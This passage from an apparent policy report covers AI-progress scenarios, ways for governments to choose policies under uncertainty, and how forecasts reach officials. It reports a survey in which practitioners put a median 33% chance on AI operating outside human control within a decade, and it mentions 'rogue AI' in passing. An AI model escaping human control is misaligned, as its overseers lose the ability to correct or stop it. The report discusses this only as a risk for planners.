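| Progress stalls | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 days |
| Progress continues | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | Over a month |

Hobbs and colleagues give a historical precedent for each path. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, at about 500 knots. The discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an accelerating rate after 2000. Because these examples were picked to fit, they show that each path has happened to some technology but not how often.

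Each path also has two variants in which some abilities improve faster than others. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but AI still can't learn much on the job. These variants help planners because the same overall rate of progress could affect a hospital that wants AI to remember patients very differently from a warehouse that wants robots.

The paper concludes that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four paths. For software, that conclusion was soon out of date. The paper used information up to October 2025, and its stall scenario has AI completing four-hour tasks in 2030. METR's estimate had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, when the paper was published. METR's November estimate of about one work week is close to the slowdown scenario's two days if the OECD means 48 hours, and well above it if the OECD means working days. Progress could still stall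 in robotics or memory, so planners can keep the stall scenario, but they should raise its starting level for software.

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Neither set of scenarios comes with probabilities, and critics worry that planners who see a stall and a take-off side by side will treat them as equally likely. The probabilities would then depend on how the scenarios divide up the future rather than on evidence. Equal weights on the five British scenarios give slower progress a 40% chance, continued progress 40% and take-off 20%. Equal weights on the OECD's four give a stall or slowdown a 50% chance, and continued progress and acceleration 25% each.

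A field experiment gives some support to this worry. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned transport experts at a US port to different scenarios. The experts spent a morning discussing their scenario and judged 15 possible investments for the next 30 years. When experts changed their judgement of an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if their group had found it useful in its scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if their group had found it wasteful. The random assignment gave them no information about which future was more likely. Some experts may have discovered real advantages they had overlooked, but giving too much weight to the future they had just imagined would produce the same pattern.

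Foresight units reply that scenarios are for testing plans, and that probabilities would give a false impression of knowledge. The Government Office for Science adds that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The future could combine parts of several, or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that probabilities are legitimate only when someone can list all possible outcomes, which is often feasible over short periods but not over long ones.

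The reply is convincing for detailed stories, since the chance that every detail of Take-Off comes true is close to zero, but it is less convincing for broad outcomes. A forecaster can ask whether AI will outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2030, and "no" covers every other possibility, including those nobody has thought of. The experts interviewed for the OECD's paper did have views on such outcomes. Their expectations for 2030 mostly matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, although they all thought a wide range was plausible.

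Planners who leave out probabilities still have to weigh scenarios against each other. A ministry that spends ten times as much on preparing for job losses as on preparing for rogue AI has implicitly judged how likely and how serious each is. A sensible compromise is to write the scenarios without probabilities, then work out how likely an outcome would have to be to change the decision.

### Finding where a policy fails

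The simplest way to use scenarios is as a stress test, where officials ask how a policy would perform in each one and what they would have to change to make it work. A two-year course that retrains office clerks is one example. In Slow Burn, few people need it. In Augmented Growth, it could do a lot of good, because many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, there may be too few jobs for the graduates, and income support would help them more. Officials might therefore pay students a living allowance during the course, with the option of continuing it afterwards.

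Five scenarios may still miss the combination of events that would ruin a policy. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed a more systematic approach, part of a field called decision making under deep uncertainty. Analysts use a computer model to simulate how a proposed policy performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, then search for what the failures have in common. This search is called "scenario discovery". *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting scenarios as sets of futures in which a policy fails to meet its goals.

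Suppose the clerks' course fails in 180 of 1,000 simulated futures (these numbers are invented). In 200 of the futures, more than 5% of office jobs disappear within two years, and the course fails in 160 of those. This condition covers 89% of the failures (160 of 180), and the course fails in 80% of the futures that meet it (160 of 200). The ministry then knows that sudden job losses are the main threat to the course, and that large but gradual losses are less of a problem. It can redesign the course, or ask forecasters for the probability of that condition, which is much easier to estimate than the probability of Take-Off.

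The approach is only as good as its model. If the model leaves out the possibility that AI will also do the new jobs, no number of simulations will reveal the omission. Simulating thousands of futures can therefore make a plan look more thoroughly tested than it is.

### Expected value and worst regret

Once planners know how each policy performs in each future, they need a way to choose. Suppose a labour ministry can keep its existing training schemes, build a new programme in stages and expand it if warning signs appear, or build the whole programme now. The table gives each option's net benefit over ten years, in billions of pounds. All the numbers are invented, including the probabilities.

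| Policy | Stall (35%) | Slower progress (40%) | Continued progress (20%) | Acceleration (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep existing schemes | 10 | 8 | 2 | −20 | 6.1 |
| Build in stages | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Build everything now | −6 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 0.6 |

By expected value, the average benefit weighted by probability, the ministry should keep its existing schemes.

A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between what it achieves and what the best available policy would have achieved. In an acceleration, for example, building everything now gains 14 and keeping the existing schemes loses 20, so the regret of keeping them is 34.

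| Policy | Stall | Slower progress | Continued progress | Acceleration | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep existing schemes | 0 | 0 | 8 | 34 | 34 |
| Build in stages | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Build everything now | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

A planner who wants the smallest worst regret would build in stages. This policy isn't the best in any scenario, but it is never very far behind the best policy. The two methods lead to different choices because acceleration has a weight of only 5% in the expected value calculation, while its low probability has no effect on worst regret.

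They agree if acceleration is a little more likely. The next table varies the probability of acceleration and keeps the other three probabilities in the same proportions to each other.

| Chance of acceleration | Policy with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Below about 6% | Keep existing schemes |
| About 6% to 34% | Build in stages |
| Above about 34% | Build everything now |

The ministry therefore only needs to know which of these ranges the probability is in. Even that can be hard for AI, because forecasters' estimates span all three. If acceleration means something like the arrival of TED-AI, the 35% to 65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give it before 2028 would justify building everything now. LEAP's median expert gives AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and would presumably give a far lower figure for 2030. A ministry that found both groups equally credible, and took their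 probabilities as 50% and 4%, would average them to 27% and build in stages.

One flaw in choosing policies by worst regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which policy is recommended. Suppose an adviser proposes an emergency programme that would gain 24 in an acceleration and lose 30 in every other scenario. Its worst regret is 40, so the ministry rejects it. But including it raises the best possible result in an acceleration from 14 to 24, which raises the regret of building in stages from 12 to 22. Building everything now still has a worst regret of 16, so it becomes the recommended policy, even though the scenarios and the results of the original three policies are unchanged.

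Worst regret is more useful for finding problems than for choosing a policy. Given the 34 in the table, the ministry should ask how likely an acceleration is, and whether a cheap measure could reduce the damage without changing the whole policy.

### Warning signs and staged commitments

Building in stages looks good in this example because the ministry expands the programme in time. If it expanded too late in an acceleration, and lost 10 instead of gaining 2, the worst regret from building in stages would be 24, and building everything now would have the smallest worst regret.

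A warning sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose the ministry expands the programme once AI can complete month-long tasks (about 167 hours) half the time, and expects serious job losses once AI can complete year-long ones (2,000 hours) at the same rate. That is a 12-fold increase, or about 3.6 doublings, which would take 14 months if task length doubles every four months and 25 months if it doubles every seven. A programme that takes a year to build would be ready in time at either pace, but one that takes three years would not.

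The ministry can shorten its response time by doing the slow parts early. It could design the courses, train some of the teachers and run a pilot with a few thousand people. An energy department could get planning permission and a grid connection for a site without building anything on it, and a parliament could pass a law whose powers begin only when a stated condition is met. The money spent on these preparations may be wasted, but they cost far less than the full programme would.

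Good warning signs also have to distinguish one scenario from another. AI's benchmark scores would rise in almost all of them, so another high score would do little to show which one is happening. The share of firms that use AI is more informative. The Government Office for Science reports that about one in four British firms use AI in 2026, and that even at those firms fewer than a third of employees use it. If a large majority of firms used AI by 2028, that would suggest Transformation Economy or Take-Off. For Open Frontier, the best sign might be how quickly freely downloadable models match the leading closed ones, which the office says now takes about three months.

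One sign is rarely enough to justify a full response. Suppose a particular sign appears in 80% of accelerations and in 10% of other futures (more invented figures). If the chance of acceleration was 5% beforehand, seeing the sign raises it to about 30%:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

By the thresholds above, the ministry should still be building in stages. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to about 77%, which is easily enough to justify the whole programme. The ministry could therefore decide now to fund the next stage after one sign and the whole programme after two. It would have to choose the signs carefully, because two that come from METR's measurements could share an error.

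The plan should also say when to cut spending. For example, if neither sign has appeared by 2029, the ministry could shrink the programme to its pilot. Even then, it should keep watching for both signs, because the outlook for Slow Burn after 2030 includes the possibility that a slowdown will leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough.

### Whether scenario exercises improve decisions

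There is little good evidence that scenario exercises improve decisions. Derbyshire and colleagues note that researchers have tested few of the 23 distinct ways of building scenarios. SOIF (2021), an organisation that promotes foresight, also acknowledged in a report for the British government that evidence of its impact was limited.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios directly with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty, using a computer tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those given scenarios chose strategies that did well over the full range of futures significantly more often. This seems to be mostly because they paid more attention to the worst futures. That is an improvement if people normally neglect the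 worst cases, but otherwise it could lead them to spend too much on protection against unlikely disasters.

Phadnis and colleagues found a similar change among 27 experts at a US federal transport agency. The experts recommended investment strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure, with options that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% before the exercise to 50% after the experts had worked with several scenarios.

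The experiment had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also described how flexible each option was, which may have suggested to participants that flexibility was desirable. The 351 pairs of recommendations came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent pairs would be.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether scenario planning makes people less overconfident, as its advocates often say it does. Students became less confident in one experiment and more confident in another. Phadnis and colleagues later found that the experts at the port had an average confidence of 81% both before and after they worked with several scenarios, although 69% of individual judgements changed.

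None of these experiments measured whether the decisions turned out well. The most famous success story is the oil company Shell, which had used scenarios before the 1973 oil crisis and responded well when prices suddenly rose. But people remember Shell because it succeeded, and nobody knows how many companies wrote scenarios that didn't help them. Phadnis and colleagues also cite a study that linked scenario planning to higher profits, but strong companies may be more likely to use it.

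A US Coast Guard case suggests that the hardest part of scenario planning may be acting on the results. EIPA's *Navigating Strategic Foresight in public administrations* reports that a Coast Guard scenario project produced ten policies meant to work in many different futures. The attacks of September 2001 then tested the service in a situation that nobody had predicted. A later Coast Guard review found that the service would have responded better if it had put the policies into practice as planned, but it had been slow to do so. Because the Coast Guard was judging itself after the event, the review is weak evidence that the policies were good, but it is better evidence that a plan can fail because nobody carries it out.

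Foresight work in other governments has similar problems. UNPOG's *Institutionalizing Foresight* (2026), a United Nations brief, reports that most foresight units remain isolated from their governments' main decisions. The European Environment Agency's review *Looking back on looking forward* found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information or lack the support of the people who matter. Agreeing on warning signs in advance should help, as long as the plan names the official who has to act and the money is already approved. Otherwise the labour ministry could recognise an acceleration at once and still have to wait for the next budget to respond.

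## Reporting forecasts to policymakers

Officials need someone to explain what a warning sign shows before they can act on it, but forecasters rarely write for them. Forecasters publish probabilities, spread over many years, for technical milestones such as a superhuman AI researcher, and revise them every few months. Officials need to know what to decide, by when, and which body has the power to carry out the decision. They also need a reason they can defend to a finance ministry or an opposition politician.

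A transport ministry can't tell from a median date of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher whether to train fewer drivers. A civil servant who puts that date in a budget request may also have to defend it after the forecaster has changed it. Officials also ask questions that are awkward for forecasters, such as "When will AI replace our clerks?" That question has no single answer, and if the forecaster gives a year, the minister will probably hear it without its range.

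*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether their actions would change that chance. It recommends asking forecasters how AI progress would differ under different investment or diplomatic policies. That would help, but such forecasts are hard to check, and it is often enough to work out what probability would change an official's decision.

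### Three cases of lost meaning

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction of when AGI would arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to correct this on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

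The authors made it easy to confuse a mode with a median by calling the scenario their best guess, which could mean either, and by putting dates on almost everything in it. The hypothetical forecaster with a mode of 2028 and a median of 2032 gave 2028 only a 20% chance. An official who heard just "2028" would prepare four years before the median, for an event that was as likely as not to come after 2032.

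Confusing a mode with a median can also make a later revision look larger than it is. At the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding was late 2029. Anyone who compared that with the title of AI 2027 would see a delay of almost three years, although part of it was only the difference between a mode and a median. Readers could also mistake the title of AI 2040 for a forecast.

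A summary can also lose meaning even when every number in it is correct. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a wave of its LEAP survey with a short blog post. Panelists had forecast when AI would beat superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

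Good Judgment objected that the post had left out a passage from the full report in which many panelists said that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, but struggles with geopolitics. Others thought the test favoured AI, partly because so many systems take it. One panelist pointed out that with enough attempts, some system will pass by chance. As a hypothetical example, if 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

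The complaint is only partly fair. The post did mention that people disagree about the milestone's significance, and Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work. But a foreign ministry considering replacing analysts with bots would need the missing passage more than the dates, because its questions are the kind on which panelists doubted AI.

The third case concerns the word "superintelligence". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which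 covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A spam filter arguably meets that definition. Forecasters use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field.

Under the order's definition, SI arrived decades ago, so a forecast that superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving by 2032 makes no sense to someone who follows the order. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in December, the same person could have thought he wanted to ban all AI. The two terms sound the same in a meeting, although the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and the order uses two capitalized words.

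Federal agencies have not completely switched from "AI" to "Super Intelligence". Giella found both terms on a State Department page, and "AI" in half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, a period that ended on 28 November. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that Trump's order left existing legal definitions alone but created a terminology problem for organisations that manage AI risks. Forecasters can avoid the problem by describing the ability they mean, for example "AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks".

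### Words and numbers for probability

Ordinary words for probability have caused trouble for much longer. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official took it to mean much lower odds. When Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

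The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes definitions of its probability phrases to prevent this. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of more than 90% and "very unlikely" means less than 10%. In a 2014 study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities that the phrases were meant to convey. Their answers were closer to 50% than the official definitions. An earlier experiment had found the same pattern even among people who could look the definitions up. Readers' estimates were closer to the definitions when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the phrase.

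British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick", which gives each phrase describing likelihood a fixed range of probabilities. The last column of this table shows where some published AI forecasts would fall.

| Phrase | Probability | AI forecast in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Human extinction by 2100, from any cause (5%, in the 2023 wording study) |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% | Deliberate pacing delays TED-AI by a year or more (19%) |
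| Unlikely | 25% to 35% | A US government-led project builds the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold (34%) |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | AGI by 2050, according to LEAP's experts (about 40%) |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% | A major AI-driven harm event by 2050 (62%) |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% | AGI before 2100 (80%) |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | – |

Because there are gaps between the ranges, analysts don't have to argue over a percentage point or two. But 50% falls into one of the gaps, so the yardstick has no phrase for the chance that an event happens by its median date, the figure that AI forecasters publish most often. The phrases also don't reflect the stakes. "Remote chance" is the correct term for a 5% risk of extinction, but it sounds like permission to ignore the risk. Budescu's results suggest that giving the number and the phrase together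 would help.

Some intelligence agencies have resisted stating probabilities as numbers. A 2015 memorandum from the US Defense Intelligence Agency rejected the use of percentages to express likelihood, and a 2007 US intelligence estimate said that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The worry is that a number makes a guess look scientific, so officials act on it too readily or stop looking for more information.

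*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public. Officials who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared. But participants who had to produce the numerical estimates themselves became more overconfident, especially those who were already poor at estimating. These were survey answers, and officials may behave differently when lives or careers depend on the choice.

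Officials are often overconfident even without that effect. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College, analyses more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time, according to ScienceBlog's *Military Leaders Think They Know More Than They Do*. Their expected Brier score on such statements is about 0.33 (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81), worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Two minutes of training improved their judgments significantly.

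These findings support giving officials numbers, but also giving them some brief training before they estimate probabilities of their own.

Probability also differs from confidence in the analysis behind it, as *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) explains. A coin landing heads and TED-AI arriving by 2032 might both have a 50% chance, but no amount of research will change the estimate for the coin, while one good experiment could move the estimate for TED-AI to 30% or 70%. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that analysts often struggle to define "confidence". One practical way to define it is by how far the probability could reasonably move before the next review.

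### How forecasts reach officials

The most formal channel is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 governments supported it. The OECD says its own four scenarios for 2030 contributed to the report's safety assessment. Officials can cite the report without choosing between rival forecasters, and no single company or campaign group controls it.

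However, broad agreement takes time and favours cautious wording. The International AI Safety Report leaves policy recommendations to governments. An official who reads the OECD's scenarios in December 2026 is using information that is 14 months old. If the task horizon has doubled every 3.6 months, it has grown about 15-fold in that time.

A private briefing can be much more current, and the official can ask what a term means. It is also a good place to agree on what would make the government reconsider its plans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two such triggers: AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or it automates more than half of AI research. By METR's measurements, the first could come soon. One more doubling would take the task horizon from one work week to two, which at the recent pace would happen around March 2027.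 But METR measures that horizon on tidy tasks at a 50% success rate, so the official and the forecaster need to specify the kind of task and the success rate before they adopt the trigger.

Hearings are public, which makes evasion harder but encourages short answers. In the US House of Representatives, a committee member usually has five minutes to question a witness. A witness who wants lawmakers to see the whole range of a forecast should put it in the written statement.

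Most officials probably first hear about a new forecast from the press. On 19 November 2026 Defense One, a news site about US defence, published Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), whose full headline says superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This gives the early end of a range but no probability, so the headline would be accurate whether the experts thought the chance of arrival next year was 2% or 60%.

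A day earlier, Mowshowitz had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He said a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, and equally bad if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Officials need both parts of this advice, which a headline would leave out.

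### What officials believe about timelines

Surveys of officials' AI timelines are rare. The most detailed recent one is reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It covers 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, respondents gave an early, a central and a late date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median central date was 2032 for that level and 2038 for the move from there to superintelligence, though 20 respondents said that move would never happen.

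The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute at almost the same time gave a conditional median of 2050. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the practitioners' dates as close to those of professional forecasters, but they compare them with the AI Futures Project's model and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI. Two of these researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and the practitioners' dates would have looked very early compared with those of its panel.

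The sample helps explain the early dates. The researchers recruited people through professional networks, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey. The survey reflects the views of well-connected specialists, most of whom believed that their colleagues were underestimating the pace of progress.

The figure "63 percent by 2032" in this survey's summary is the share of respondents whose central date was 2032 or earlier, but readers could easily mistake it for a probability.

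*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that one of the authors said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median probability was 33%, which is "unlikely" on the British yardstick, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The survey also found that 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, which is a serious finding but does not show that they were very confident it would happen.

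Another widely repeated result is that 61% rated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people, less than a third of the sample.

There is less evidence about legislators. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger had one AI model search for every US Congress member's public statements on AI and another score them. About 20 members, fewer than one in twenty, appeared to take AGI seriously in their statements, and the search found no substantial quotes from 151. The scores are noisy, and a commenter who works in policy warned that politicians' statements can differ from both their beliefs and their votes.

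*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, before most of the progress that has changed forecasters' minds. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of national officials since. A forecaster preparing a briefing should therefore ask what the official already expects, because someone who assumes AGI by 2032 needs different information from someone who has never considered it.

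### Reasons for distrust

Officials have good reasons to be wary of what AI companies tell them. Several practitioners in the US survey said the government lacks the expertise to check companies' claims, and some accused companies of defining AGI in ways that attract investment. A company with a stake in a forecast can still be right, but its statements are weaker evidence if it would have made them whether or not they were true.

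Suppose an official gives some AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving within two years, and a company announces that it is coming. If the company would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the announcement should raise the official's estimate only to about 27%. An independent evaluator who would say so 60% of the time when it is true and 10% when it is false should raise it to 60%. (All these figures are invented.)

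Mowshowitz asked why forecasters had needed METR's visit to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace. For an official, the companies' stake in the answer is reason enough to want outside confirmation. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, which leaves a minister with little to say when a legislator asks for the evidence. Governments handle similar problems in intelligence work by having a few people with security clearance read the secret material and tell others whether it supports the conclusion. The same arrangement could work for evidence from AI companies.

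The way a forecast is produced can also be a weakness. Language models did the primary drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, while researchers directed, checked and revised the text. RAND deserves credit for disclosing this, but an official who relies on the document should expect questions about who wrote it.

Changing a forecast's date damages the forecaster's credibility more than it should. If a forecaster says 2027, then 2030, then 2027 again, an official may conclude that the forecaster knows nothing. Revisions are easier to interpret when forecasters report the probability for a fixed date. Suppose the invented forecaster with a 2032 median moves every date two years later. "The forecast has slipped from 2032 to 2034" sounds like a failure. The same revision lowers the probability that the event happens by the end of 2032 from 53% to 45%,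 which would change few decisions about that year. But the probability for 2028 falls from 20% to zero, which could matter a lot to anyone making decisions about that year.

Forecasters can also say in advance how much they expect to revise their forecasts, and explain each revision when they make it. Officials should be more cautious about a forecaster's other results if the revision corrects a faulty model, but need not be if it responds to surprising new data.

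### A one-page briefing

Suppose a tax authority is deciding whether to sign a ten-year software maintenance contract. The authority, its costs and the probabilities in this briefing are invented, but the figure for OpenAI's agents is real. The claim is about the authority's own work, so staff can check it against their job records without deciding whether AGI exists.

> This note is for the head of digital services, who must decide by 31 March 2027 whether to sign the software maintenance contract as offered or pay £3 million more for the right to leave at the end of 2032. We recommend buying the right to leave. AI is likely (65%) to complete at least half of the authority's software maintenance jobs by 31 December 2032, with staff only checking the results. Our confidence is low, and the estimate could reasonably move to anywhere between 45% and 80% by mid-2028. Leaving would save £30 million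 if the forecast comes true and nothing if it does not, so the right to leave is worth buying at any probability above 10% (3 ÷ 30). OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the tasks its researchers delegate that would take a person two to four hours, while a typical maintenance job takes an engineer two weeks (80 hours). Going from three hours to 80 takes about 4.7 doublings. AI would get there in July 2028 if the length of task it can complete doubles every four months, in September 2029 at seven months and in June 2032 at 14 months. Old code and security approval could then delay its use by several years. The forecast assumes that the supply of AI chips continues without a major interruption and that the authority can run a leading model securely. It already includes a one-in-ten chance that a new law keeps AI away from tax software, and such a ban would cut the probability to below 5%. In early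 2028 the chief engineer will run a trial that gives AI 100 real maintenance jobs. If AI completes 40 or more, the probability rises to about 80%, and if it completes fewer than 10, the probability falls to about 45%. The chief engineer will review the forecast on 30 June 2028.
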